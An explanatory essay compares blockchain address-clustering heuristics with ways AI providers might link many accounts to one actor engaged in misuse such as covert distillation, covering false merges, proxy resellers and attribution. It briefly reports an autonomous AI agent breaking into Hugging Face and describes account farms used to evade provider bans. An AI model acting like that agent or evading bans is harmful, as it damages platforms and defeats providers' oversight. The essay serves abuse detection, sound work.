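# Linking AI accounts to a single actor with methods from blockchain address clustering

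## What address clustering and account linking try to establish

Address clustering groups blockchain addresses that appear to have one owner. An address is a pseudonymous identifier that can receive and spend coins. One person can create any number of them, so analysts who want to follow a person's money first have to work out which addresses belong together. Companies that sell access to AI models face a similar problem, because one actor may spread misuse of a model over many accounts so that little of it is visible in any one customer record. Account linking aims to identify which accounts belong to the same actor.

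In both cases, the problem arises because new identifiers are easy to get. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how cooperation changes when people can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. They found that much cooperation can survive through a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. For an AI provider, the equivalent would be tight limits on every new account, including those of honest newcomers.

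Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguishes an entity (the real party sending messages) from an identity (the persistent label that others see). Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for the match between the two, one entity can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large system meets. Testing participants' resources doesn't prevent this, because an entity with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ten participants. Bitcoin has no central authority, by design. An AI provider could act as one because it issues every account, but only as far as it checks who is applying.

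Where those checks are weak, limiting or banning one account achieves little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with new accounts replacing banned ones. Providers also want to link accounts because requests that look harmless individually may reveal a harmful purpose when read together. The user-level defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) works only if the provider can tie a person's activity across sessions to a stable identifier, such as an account. The paper suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable identities harder to get, which is another form of the newcomer's dues.

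### A Bitcoin transaction

Bitcoin keeps a public record of every transaction. Owners sign transactions with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An address is roughly a shortened form of a public key, and whoever holds the private key can spend the coins at that address. Nakamoto's 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, which proposed the system, defines a coin as a chain of these signatures, each transferring the coin to the next owner.

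A transaction has inputs, which are the coins it uses up, and outputs, which are the new amounts it creates and the addresses that receive them. Suppose Alice has 0.6 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and wants to pay a shop 0.9. Neither amount is enough, so her wallet uses both as inputs and signs with both keys. She cannot spend part of an input, so the transaction must use the whole 1.1. One output sends 0.9 to the shop's address, S. Another sends 0.199 back to Alice as change, at a new address, C, that her wallet has just made. The remaining 0.001 is a fee to the network.

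The record shows A, B, C and S with their amounts but no names, and nothing in the protocol marks C as the change and S as the payment. A stranger can still guess that A and B have one owner, because the transaction carries signatures for both. Analysts call this the common-input rule. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, describe how a later transaction can reveal the change. If Alice later spends the coins at C together with other coins at A, the same rule links C to her, and anyone can then tell that C was the change in the first transaction.

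Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, advised users to use a new key pair for each transaction so that their payments would not be linked to a common owner. Nakamoto acknowledged that "some linking is still unavoidable" when a transaction has several inputs.

### How a provider sees its customers

An AI provider's records are private, and the identifiers in them are nested. The smallest unit is the request, a single text sent to the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) is about tracing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act with some independence. The paper assumes that the provider logs each request's input, output, time, session and account. Software usually sends its requests with an API key, a secret string that lets it use the model and charges the use to an account. The account is the customer record, which may hold several keys and may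 belong to a larger organisation.

Anthropic's *Admin API* documentation describes an organisation as having members with different roles, and workspaces that hold members and keys. A key may act for a person or for a "service account", which is a non-human identity for automated software. Other keys belong to a workspace and keep working after the organisation removes the member who created them, so a key does not reliably identify a person. Within one organisation, the provider has nothing to infer, because the customer has already declared which keys and members belong together. Linking here therefore concerns two organisations or two individual accounts that have no formal tie.

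Many requests come through companies that build products on the model or resell access to it, and the provider knows only what those companies pass on about the people behind the requests. Anthropic's *User Profiles* let a platform register its end users, or companies to which it resells Claude, and tag each request with the relevant profile, but Anthropic does not verify the details. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommend, but do not require, a stable "safety identifier" for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one individual without blocking the rest of the organisation. OpenAI also asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which leaves those customers to deal with the ease of creating new identifiers.

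OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that if a customer sends no user identifier, all of that customer's end users share one identity upstream, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the whole account.

Proxy networks also resell access through pools of accounts, often against the provider's terms. In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quoted an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Single subscriptions are also shared. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers.

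A single actor can use many accounts, and many people can also share an account. Bitcoin has a similar problem to some extent, since an exchange controls addresses that hold its customers' coins, but an AI provider encounters it at every layer of its records.

### Controller, intermediary, campaign

When an investigator says that some accounts "are linked", the word can cover three different claims:

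- **Same controller:** one person or organisation holds the credentials and decides what the accounts do.
- **Same intermediary:** the accounts' traffic passes through one service, such as a reseller or a proxy network.
- **Same campaign:** the accounts serve one common purpose, whoever controls them.

None of these implies another. A freelancer with a work account and a private one controls both but may use them for unrelated purposes. Ten employees of one company may use their personal accounts in the same campaign, even though no single person controls all ten.

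Proxy networks complicate the claim that linked accounts belong to a single actor. Anthropic describes one that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. (Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs, and it is illicit when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms.) The operator controlled all of those accounts, but the prompts sent through them came from different people. A provider that bans the whole set acts against the operator but also cuts off customers who had no part in any distillation. Some of those customers may have broken the rules by buying access there, but that is a different and much smaller offence.

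In a parallel case from social media, *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), a study of influence campaigns on Twitter/X, found service providers that worked for several campaigns and apps that appeared in more than one. It treats this reuse as a useful signal for detection and attribution. Reuse is useful evidence, but mostly of a shared supplier, since two campaigns that rent the same tool may have different clients. The study also found gaming apps that used people's accounts to boost content without their knowledge, so those accounts were part of a campaign even though their owners had only installed a game.

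Address clustering, as Möser and Narayanan define it, aims only to identify addresses under common control. Anyone who applies its methods to AI accounts has to check whether the evidence points to common control or only to a shared supplier or purpose.

### Attribution

A cluster can be correct without identifying the person or organisation behind it. Naming them, which is called attribution, requires further evidence. Anthropic named three AI laboratories in its February report. Coordinated prompts alone would not have identified them, so Anthropic relied on details such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of a laboratory's senior staff.

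Once someone names the owner of one address or account in a cluster, that name gets attached to all the others. Nakamoto saw this as the main privacy risk of linking, because if the owner of one key is revealed, the links may reveal that owner's other transactions. If the cluster is wrong, the name also gets attached to addresses or accounts that belong to other people.

The name on a single account can also mislead. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys. An investigator who relied only on the customer record would accuse the key's registered owner, who is a victim. According to the same report, sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people.

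Chocron and colleagues use "attribution" in a narrower sense, for tracing a harmful agent back to the provider account that ran it. This is hard because only the victim sees the damage and only the provider sees the account. In 2026, for example, an autonomous agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own evaluations, but nobody knew that these were the same event until the two investigations met. This kind of tracing identifies an account, but not who is behind it or what other accounts they hold.

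### False merges and false splits

A method that groups accounts can make two kinds of error. A false split puts accounts with the same controller into different clusters, which leaves an abusive actor with working accounts when the provider bans the others. A false merge puts accounts with different controllers into one cluster, so an innocent user may lose access or come under scrutiny for what a stranger did. Lost access may be hard to restore, since OpenAI notes that it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier.

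Two standard measures distinguish false merges from false splits by counting pairs of accounts. Pairwise precision is the share of linked pairs that actually have the same controller, and false merges lower it. Pairwise recall is the share of all same-controller pairs that the method links, and false splits lower it.

Suppose Dana controls accounts 1, 2, 3 and 4, Eli controls account 5 and Farah controls account 6. The six accounts make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and only the six pairs among Dana's accounts share a controller. A method puts 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster, leaves 4 by itself, and joins 5 and 6, perhaps because Eli and Farah work in the same office. It has therefore linked the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 5–6. Three of these four links are right, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. The method has found three of Dana's six pairs, so recall is 3/6, or 50%. The table compares this result with those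 of a very cautious method and a very greedy one.

| Clusters | Pairs linked | Correct pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6} | 4 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| {1, 2}, all others alone | 1 | 1 | 100% | 17% |
| All six together | 15 | 6 | 40% | 100% |

The cautious method misses most of Dana's activity, though it harms no innocent people. The greedy method finds all of Dana's accounts but also wrongly groups Eli's and Farah's accounts with them.

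Such a score depends on which claim the method is meant to support. If Eli and Farah both buy their access through one reseller, the link between accounts 5 and 6 is wrong as evidence that one actor controls both, but correct as evidence that they share an intermediary. The same output would therefore have a different precision depending on the claim.

Counting pairs also gives large clusters much more weight. A network of 20,000 accounts contains 199,990,000 pairs. Suppose that a method finds the whole network but also adds one innocent user's account. That creates 20,000 false pairs, but precision is still 99.99%. If the same method missed a thousand small actors with two accounts each, it would miss only a thousand pairs, and recall would stay above 99.999%. A provider with high scores on both measures could still have banned innocent people and overlooked most of the actors it was looking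 for, so it needs to count the people affected as well as the pairs.

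## How blockchain analysts infer that addresses share an owner

Blockchain analysts use several rules to infer that two addresses share an owner. Each rule combines an observation from the public record with an assumption about how people or their wallet software behave. The observation is rarely in doubt, so disputes over whether a cluster of addresses has a single owner are usually about the assumption.

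### Addresses that spend together

A valid Bitcoin transaction needs a signature for every input, so when a transaction spends coins from addresses A and B, whoever held each key must have approved the payment. Under the common-input rule, the analyst assumes that one party held both keys and infers that A and B have the same controller.

Nakamoto (2008) treated that conclusion as certain, writing that transactions with several inputs "necessarily reveal that their inputs were owned by the same owner". Reid and Harrigan (2011), in *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*, quoted the sentence and applied it to every Bitcoin transaction up to July 2011. They built a network of public keys, linked any two that were inputs to the same transaction, and counted each connected group as one user. Of 1,253,054 keys, 458,017 fell into 86,641 groups, or about five keys per group. The other 795,037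 keys, almost two-thirds, had no links.

Two years later, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013), in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, called the rule "quite safe". They reasoned that different owners would need to reveal their private keys to each other, which is unlikely. This isn't quite right, because each owner can sign for their own input without revealing the key. Schnoering, Porthaux and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Heuristic-Based Address Clustering for Bitcoin*, give a better reason. A single owner can compute all the signatures alone, while several owners have to coordinate, so a single owner is the more reasonable guess. This argument rests on convenience, so it is weaker when people have a good reason to coordinate.

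*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) describes the assumption as "not true in the general case" but useful in practice. It attributes this usefulness partly to people reusing addresses and merging coins from different addresses when they could have avoided it. Users could drop both habits without any change to the protocol.

### From pairs to clusters

Analysts combine links between addresses across transactions. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another from B and C, the analyst concludes that all three have one controller, even though A and C never appeared in the same transaction.

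Analysts usually compute this with an algorithm called union-find, which gives each cluster one representative address. The "find" step follows pointers from an address to its cluster's representative, and the "union" step merges two clusters by pointing one representative at the other. Suppose there are five addresses, K, L, M, N and P, and three transactions with two inputs each.

| Step | Inputs | What the algorithm does | Clusters afterwards |
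|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Each address represents itself | {K}, {L}, {M}, {N}, {P} |
| Transaction 1 | K, L | Points L at K | {K, L}, {M}, {N}, {P} |
| Transaction 2 | M, N | Points N at M | {K, L}, {M, N}, {P} |
| Transaction 3 | L, M | Finds K from L, then points M at K | {K, L, M, N}, {P} |

N now leads to M, and M leads to K, so all four addresses are in one cluster. K and N have never shared a transaction, and only Transaction 3 joins their halves of the cluster. P stays alone because it never appeared as an input alongside another address. The order of the transactions doesn't affect the final clusters.

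The algorithm is also fast. One transaction in Reid and Harrigan's data had sixteen inputs, which makes 120 pairs of keys, but union-find needs only 15 merges to put them all in one cluster. Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025) used it in *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* to cluster every address that had appeared on the Cardano blockchain over more than five years. However, basic union-find cannot split a cluster, so an analyst who learns that Transaction 3 was misleading has to rebuild the affected clusters without it.

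Even when every link is correct, one owner's addresses can remain split across several clusters. When Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the common-input rule, they found 20 clusters that all belonged to Mt. Gox, then a major Bitcoin exchange. They suggest that large services spread their funds this way to limit the damage if a thief breaks into one part.

### Guessing which output is the change

Rules for identifying change outputs can link some addresses that the common-input rule misses. If the analyst can tell which output of a payment is the change, they add its address to the sender's cluster.

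In the earlier example, Alice used 0.6 bitcoin from A and 0.5 from B to pay the shop 0.9 at S, and got 0.199 back at C. Several clues suggest to a stranger that C is the change, but each can mislead. Möser and Narayanan compiled 26 variants of rules based on such clues, including the rules used in the last three rows of this table.

| Clue | Why it points to C | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
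| New address | C has never appeared before, while the shop has used S for earlier sales | The shop's address may be new and the change address old |
| Round amount | People choose round prices, and 0.9 is rounder than 0.199 | A price in dollars rarely converts to a round amount of bitcoin |
| Unnecessary input | If 0.199 were the payment, the 0.6 at A would have covered it alone | A wallet may combine coins for other reasons, such as tidying up small amounts |
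| Address type | C has the same technical format as A and B, and S has a different one | Alice's wallet may have switched to a newer format |

Meiklejohn and colleagues turned the new-address clue into a strict rule. They label an output address as change only if it has never appeared on the blockchain before and every other output address in the transaction has. They exclude transactions that create new coins or send change back to an input address. If two output addresses are both new, the rule can't identify which is change.

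They acknowledge that this rule rests on an "idiom of use" and not on the protocol. Many wallets automatically create a new change address and never use it again, so even the owner may not know the address. But some wallets let users choose where the change goes. If a customer sends change to an old address and pays a shop at a new one, the rule mistakes the shop's address for the change address and merges the customer with the shop. Change rules therefore typically err by merging two parties who did business with each other. Because popular services do business with so many people, a few such mistakes can badly distort the clusters. In an early version of the analysis, these mistakes put Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road in one cluster.

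Whether an address counts as change can also depend on when the analyst looks. An address that has appeared only once may receive another payment the next day and no longer fit the definition. As a precaution, Meiklejohn and colleagues waited a week before labelling an address as change. Change rules still greatly increase the number of addresses an analyst can name. The researchers had made 344 transactions with known services and tagged 1,070 addresses by hand. With the refined change rule, they used those tags to name clusters containing more than 1.8 million addresses.

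Schnoering and colleagues try to define "round" precisely. They reason that people often think in dollars, so the relevant degree of rounding depends on the exchange rate. Let p be the price in dollars of one satoshi (a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), and let x be a small sum such as one dollar. They take the largest whole number i for which 10^i satoshis are worth no more than x, which is log10(x/p) rounded down. At $50,000 per bitcoin, p is $0.0005 and x/p is 2,000, so i is 3. A payment of 2,500,000 satoshis looks deliberate because it is a multiple of 1,000, while an output of 1,783,412 satoshis is not and looks like change.

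This works when people choose a round number of satoshis, but not when shops set prices in dollars. At $51,237 per bitcoin, a $20 purchase comes to about 39,034 satoshis. Möser and Narayanan found that rules based on amounts and address types applied to fewer transactions over time, and they think this is probably because round values have become less common.

### Wallet fingerprints

Wallet programs differ in how they build transactions, and those differences can serve as a fingerprint. Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022), in *How to Peel a Million*, describe each transaction by four features with two possible values each:

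- whether the sender can still replace it with a version that pays a higher fee
- whether it has a "locktime", which keeps it from taking effect before a certain point in the blockchain
- whether its version number is 1 or 2
- whether it uses SegWit, a newer format that stores signatures separately

These features help identify which output is change. Alice's wallet will create the transaction that later spends the coins at C, while the shop's wallet will create the one that spends the coins at S. If Alice's payment had a locktime, and only one of its two outputs is later spent in a transaction with a locktime, that output is probably hers. Möser and Narayanan make no guess when both outputs match.

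A fingerprint is useful only if one owner's transactions look alike and differ from those of other owners. Kappos and colleagues examined 120 clusters that they had built with the common-input rule and found that behaviour within a cluster was quite consistent. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four features, 76 clusters used only one, and none used more than six.

The clusters mostly differed in their features, but 26 of them had the same four features and address type, all matching the default settings of the standard Bitcoin wallet software. Those 26 clusters form 325 pairs that this fingerprint can't distinguish. A match on a rare combination of features is much stronger evidence of a shared owner than a match on default settings, which shows little more than use of the same program. A mismatch doesn't prove that the owners are different, because people change or update their software.

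### Peel chains

An analyst who can identify change can follow a large sum through many payments. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe this pattern as a peeling chain, now usually called a peel chain. A mining pool, whose members share the work and rewards of creating new bitcoins, might start with 25 bitcoins at one address. It pays 0.1 to a member and sends the remaining 24.9 to a new change address. It then pays the next member from that address, and so on, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of payments. The analyst concludes that one party made all the payments, and leaves the recipients out of that party's cluster.

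The researchers tried this on an address widely associated with Silk Road. That address sent 158,336 bitcoins to a single new address in 2012, and the money was then split into three amounts, each of which began a peel chain. The researchers followed 100 payments along each chain and found that 54 of the 300 went to known exchanges. Investigators could then see which companies might hold a customer record for the recipient, but not who owned the original address.

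Kappos and colleagues use a broader definition, in which transactions may have any number of inputs and outputs as long as a change output connects each one to the next. To find the next transaction, their algorithm first looks at where the cluster usually puts its change, since many programs always put it first or last. It then checks whether a candidate output's address type, and the features of the transaction that spends it, already occur in the cluster. If exactly one output passes, the algorithm moves on to the transaction that spends it; otherwise it stops.

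This method follows the wrong output only when exactly one recipient happens to have the sender's features and the sender has either departed from established habits or produced no change. That should be rare, though less so when both parties use the same popular wallet. Tracing a chain backwards is riskier because a transaction can have several inputs, and some of them may be payments from other people with similar software.

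A long chain of steps is less reliable, even when each step is likely to be right, because each step depends on the one before. If every step had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, the chance of getting 100 steps right would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### One key behind several addresses

Linking addresses through a reused public key involves much less guesswork about behaviour than any of these rules. Bitcoin has several address formats, and software can derive an address in each of them from the same public key. The addresses look unrelated, but the owner's first spend from one of them reveals the key, and anyone can then derive the others.

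Stütz, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies*, applied this to six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. They found 1,604,614 keys that appeared in at least two of them. Of these, 1,429,008 had been used to sign transactions in more than one cryptocurrency, which they call active reuse. In passive reuse, an address derived from the key only receives coins on the other chain. Anyone can send coins to an address, so passive reuse is not evidence of what the key's owner chose to do.

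Within Bitcoin, key reuse allowed the researchers to merge only about 2 million of 619 million clusters, a reduction of a third of one percent. It is mainly useful because it links addresses that have never been spent together in a transaction.

This kind of link proves that one private key controls both addresses, but analysts still have to assume that only one party has that key. The assumption is usually a good one. Smolenkova, Larionov and colleagues (2026) write in *Quality over Quantity* that such a link "inherently produces no false merges", because the cryptography proves that the public keys are identical. However, different people can share a key. Meiklejohn and colleagues give the example of Casascius, a company that sold physical bitcoins. The company knew the private key inside each coin, the buyer learned it on receiving the coin, and an exchange learned it too if the buyer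 redeemed the coin there. Stütz and colleagues name theft or loss of a key as an exception, along with schemes in which several parties jointly produce one signature. They also found 279 keys weak enough that a stranger might guess them.

Stütz and colleagues also used Bitcoin clusters to group 497,289 Ethereum addresses. If the common-input rule groups several keys on Bitcoin, the Ethereum addresses derived from those keys can be grouped too. The match between each Bitcoin key and its Ethereum address is cryptographic, but the grouping of the keys is as uncertain as it was on Bitcoin, so any false merge carries over.

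### When the keys belong to different people

CoinJoin breaks the assumption behind the common-input rule. *Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values* (Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a transaction that several users create together to hide which inputs paid for which outputs. Each participant registers some coins and chooses outputs of the same total value, less fees. Everyone then checks the result and signs for their own inputs. Every input carries a valid signature, as in any other transaction, but the keys belong to different people.

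In one common CoinJoin design, five participants might each put in the same amount and receive that amount at a new address. Because the amounts are equal, an observer could match the five inputs to the five outputs in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The common-input rule would put all five input addresses in one cluster, along with every other address that any of them has ever been spent with. If Transaction 3 in the union-find example was a CoinJoin, K and L may belong to one person and M and N to another, in which case the algorithm has wrongly put two people's addresses in one cluster.

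People use CoinJoins for ordinary financial privacy as well as to hide the proceeds of crime. Participants can lose some of that privacy if they later spend several of their outputs in one ordinary transaction. Gavenda and colleagues looked for such transactions after CoinJoins of three major designs. They estimated that the number of equal outputs that a given output could be confused with fell by 10 to 50% on average. The estimate depends on the common-input rule, since it assumes that outputs later spent together have one owner.

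Analysts usually try to recognise CoinJoins and exclude them, which works only as well as the recognition does. Gavenda and colleagues report that the detector in a popular analysis program, which may have been adequate in 2019, misclassified many CoinJoins of later designs. Smolenkova and colleagues avoid that problem with a broad definition, counting any transaction with more than one input address and more than one output address as a CoinJoin. Alice's payment to the shop would qualify, although she made it alone. Excluding all such transactions therefore prevents many false merges but causes many false splits. PayJoin, a variant in which the recipient of a payment contributes an input, can look like an ordinary purchase, so a filter for typical CoinJoins may miss it.

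Shared custody causes a different problem, because one company does hold all the keys but the money belongs to its customers. Meiklejohn and colleagues define the controller of an address as the party expected to take part in its transactions. By that definition, a wallet service that holds coins for its users controls every address it generates. Grouping those addresses correctly identifies who controls them, but it would be badly wrong to infer that the money has a single owner.

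A service can also operate through another service. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) describes a test trade through Changelly, a currency-swapping service. The coins arrived from an address labeled as belonging to a separate exchange, HitBTC. Changelly may therefore have been trading through an account at HitBTC, in which case a cluster built from that payment would combine Changelly's activity with everything else at the exchange. The researchers chose not to use common-input clusters in that study.

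### Ethereum, where nothing is spent together

Ethereum keeps a running balance for each address. The owner can send any part of the balance, so there is no change to return. An ordinary transaction also has only one sending address, so the common-input rule has no direct counterpart, as Stütz and colleagues note. Ethereum is the closer model for API accounts because a provider charges each request to a single account.

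Analysts instead have to look at what several addresses do separately. Stütz and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Victor proposed three rules for doing this and used them to group a substantial share of Ethereum's active addresses.

One of Victor's rules uses exchange deposit addresses. An exchange usually gives each customer a separate deposit address so that it knows whose balance to credit. *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) describes a customer who sent about 174.66 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a deposit address at the exchange Binance. Binance later moved the money to its "hot wallet", the main address it pays from. Analysts can recognise a deposit address because it receives money from outside the exchange and passes it on to a known exchange wallet.

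Suppose addresses X and Y have both sent money to deposit address D. The analyst assumes that people pay into their own exchange accounts and concludes that X and Y belong to the same customer. D itself belongs to the exchange. If the analyst also put D in the customer's cluster, D would connect the customer to the hot wallet and, through it, to all the other customers.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that people pay only into their own accounts. Someone might repay a friend by sending money straight to the friend's deposit address, and the rule would merge the two friends. X might also be another exchange's hot wallet, which sends withdrawals to the deposit addresses of many unrelated people. An analyst has to recognise and exclude such services, or the rule will merge their customers.

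Another rule applies to airdrops, in which a project gives free digital tokens to many addresses. Some people register many addresses to collect more than their share, then move all the tokens to one address. When several addresses send their airdropped tokens to the same address, the analyst infers that one person controls all of those addresses. But the same pattern would appear if a trader bought the tokens from many separate recipients, or if the recipients all sold them through one exchange.

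Victor's remaining rule relies on the permission a token's owner can give another address to spend it. Often that address belongs to a program, such as an automated trading service. If it belongs to an ordinary user, it may well be a second address of the owner's. But people also authorise relatives or employees, and fraudsters trick victims into giving them permission.

Unlike the common-input rule, the deposit rule relies on evidence from how exchanges operate. An exchange gives each customer a separate deposit address for its own bookkeeping. Ethereum's protocol doesn't require this, and the rule would stop working at any exchange that changed the practice.

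### What the protocol can and cannot settle

Analysts can use the protocol to establish which keys authorised a payment and which addresses derive from the same key. They can also use it to show that a clustering rule can fail. For example, CoinJoin lets strangers combine inputs in one transaction, so common inputs don't always share an owner. But analysts have to measure people's behaviour to learn how often strangers build transactions together, or how many people pay into a friend's exchange account.

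Such measurements are hard to get because few owners reveal their addresses. Schnoering and colleagues remark that the choice of a rule therefore "primarily relies on conviction". They measure how much each rule reduces the number of clusters, which is easier. This measure is useful for simplifying a large dataset, but it can't show that the clusters are right, because a rule that merged every address into one cluster would get the best possible score.

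The same rule can also be more accurate for some owners than for others. Müller and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, found that the reliability of the common-input rule varies by measure and by service, and that the rule fails almost completely for some services. They want prosecutors and judges to consider this before treating a cluster as grounds for suspicion or for seizing assets.

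## Which provider records could support the same inference

The common-input rule relies on an event that has no counterpart in an AI provider's records. Alice needed the keys to both addresses to pay the shop because neither of her coins was large enough alone. An API request carries only one key, so even someone with fifty accounts never needs two of them to approve the same request. A customer with a large job sends more requests, each of which is complete without the others.

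A provider therefore has to infer links from what accounts have in common. Two accounts may depend on the same secret, such as an administrator's login. They may use the same resource, such as a payment card or an internet connection, or they may only behave alike. A shared secret is fairly close to the evidence Bitcoin analysts use. But most of a provider's signals are shared resources or similar behaviour, and both are common among unrelated people.

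### The signals compared

The table ranks signals by how directly they show control, starting with the most direct. The ranking is based on reasoning about what each signal requires, not on measured error rates, and the facts of a particular case can justify a different order.

| Signal | Nearest blockchain rule | What must be true for the link to hold | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential or administrator | Reuse of one public key | Only one party has the secret and uses it for its own purposes | A contractor manages accounts for several clients |
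| Verified identity | None on the ledger; an exchange's customer record comes closest | The person who passed the check runs the accounts | A manager opens accounts for colleagues |
| Payment instrument | Deposit-address rule | Whoever pays also decides what the accounts do | An employer or parent pays for several people |
| Device | None, because the ledger records no machines | One person uses the device | A family or a laboratory shares a computer |
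| Network address | Matching transactions to the internet addresses that first broadcast them | Few unrelated people connect from that address | An office, university or mobile network puts many people behind one address |
| Metadata that names a person | Outside information that names an address's owner | The name is genuine and belongs to whoever runs the account | The person is a reseller's customer, or the subject of the request |
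| Synchronised timing | Time-of-day profiles | One person or program directs the accounts | Users share a time zone or a deadline |
| Prompt template | Wallet fingerprint | Few other people have the text | Strangers use the same public software |

### How directly each signal shows control

Someone who signs in as the administrator of two organisations exercises control over both, because they can create keys, remove members and change payment details in each. But a contractor may have the same technical control over the accounts of five small businesses while each business decides what its own account is for. The contractor's login then shows that the five accounts share an administrator, which isn't enough to link them to a single actor.

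A verified identity shows who opened an account, which is usually but not always who runs it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. A check at that stage is better evidence of who runs the account now than one the customer passed at registration a year earlier.

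A shared payment card shows who pays. Its closest blockchain counterpart is the deposit-address rule, which links Ethereum addresses that pay into the same exchange account. Wu, McTighe and colleagues (2022), in *Tutela*, built this rule into a public tool that gives its links a confidence score. The tool has to guess which addresses are deposit addresses, so it looks for ones that quickly pass on almost exactly what they receive. The score for a suspected deposit address is

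κ = 1 − ½ × (difference in amount / 0.01) − ½ × (delay in blocks / 3,200)

where 0.01 ether and 3,200 blocks are the largest gaps that the tool accepts. If an address receives 1 ether and forwards 0.998 ether 320 blocks later, its score is 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85.

Wu and colleagues reason that any uncertainty about a cluster must come from uncertainty about which addresses are deposit addresses. This overlooks people who pay into a friend's exchange account. A provider can see for certain that two accounts use the same card, so an equivalent score would be 1 for every match, even when twenty employees' accounts share one company card. An exact match on the card number doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether the payer decides how the accounts are used.

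A shared device is better evidence than a shared network address, because fewer people are likely to use the same device. Bitcoin's ledger records neither, but researchers have tried to collect network addresses separately. In *Could Network Information Facilitate Address Clustering in Bitcoin?*, Neudecker and Hartenstein connected two monitoring computers to every reachable machine in the Bitcoin network and recorded which machine first sent them each transaction. After discarding doubtful cases, they could assign a network address to about 10% of 96.5 million transactions. Fewer than 8% of Bitcoin address clusters were conspicuously associated with a single network address.

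Part of that poor result comes from a measurement problem that a provider doesn't have, since its customers connect to it directly. But Neudecker and Hartenstein also point to changing IP addresses, routers that put several users behind one address, and wallet services that act for their users. All three have equivalents in a provider's logs, with resellers in place of wallet services.

Metadata that names a person can be poor evidence of who controls an account, even when it is excellent evidence of who wrote a request. The blockchain counterpart is outside information that an investigator attaches to an address or cluster. Fröwis (2020) gives as examples the exchange that hosts a wallet and the account holder's personal details. In a provider's records, a name may belong to one of a reseller's many customers or to somebody the request is about. A recruiter who pastes a CV into a prompt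 sends the applicant's name and email address, and recruiters at several companies may paste in the same CV.

Timing and prompt templates come last because they show only that accounts behave alike. Social-media researchers use similar evidence, and *TeleTwin* (2026) describes one general method as linking accounts by "unexpectedly similar behaviour". An analyst has to know how often unrelated accounts are that similar before calling a similarity unexpected. For example, many unrelated accounts become busy at nine in the morning or resume at the same minute when an outage ends.

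A method that searches for similar accounts always returns some. Wu and colleagues added such a method because their users had limited success finding clusters with the deposit-address rule. It represents each address as a point, placed according to which other addresses it deals with, and returns the nearest points. It returns the same number of neighbours for every address, even if the owner has only one address.

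Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain is Watching You*, measured how well such similarities identify Ethereum addresses with the same owner. They took 129 pairs of addresses, each pair registered under one public name. For each pair, they ranked 3,321 addresses by resemblance to one member and recorded how high the other ranked. They tried three measures of resemblance, based on the time of day when addresses were active, the fees they paid and the network of addresses they dealt with. The network worked best, giving about 1.6 bits of information about the owner, which cuts the candidates by about two thirds, from 3,321 to roughly 1,100. A provider has richer data and might do better, but a resemblance of that strength would justify only a closer look at an account.

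Several weak similarities can together be strong evidence if the analyst chooses them before searching the records. In the tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose, an investigator secretly selects several ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and way of framing a topic, and builds them into material that an agent will read. The provider then searches a narrow period of its logs for a session that contains enough of them. Many sessions involve an angry caller, but few contain the whole combination. An analyst who instead compares two busy accounts first and then lists whatever they share could find a rare combination in almost any pair.

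### A public ledger and a private log

Anyone, including a person whose address was put in the wrong cluster, can download Bitcoin's ledger, repeat a clustering and look for mistakes. Because a provider's logs are private, a customer who loses access because of a shared network address usually can't find out that this was the reason, let alone show that many other people use the same address.

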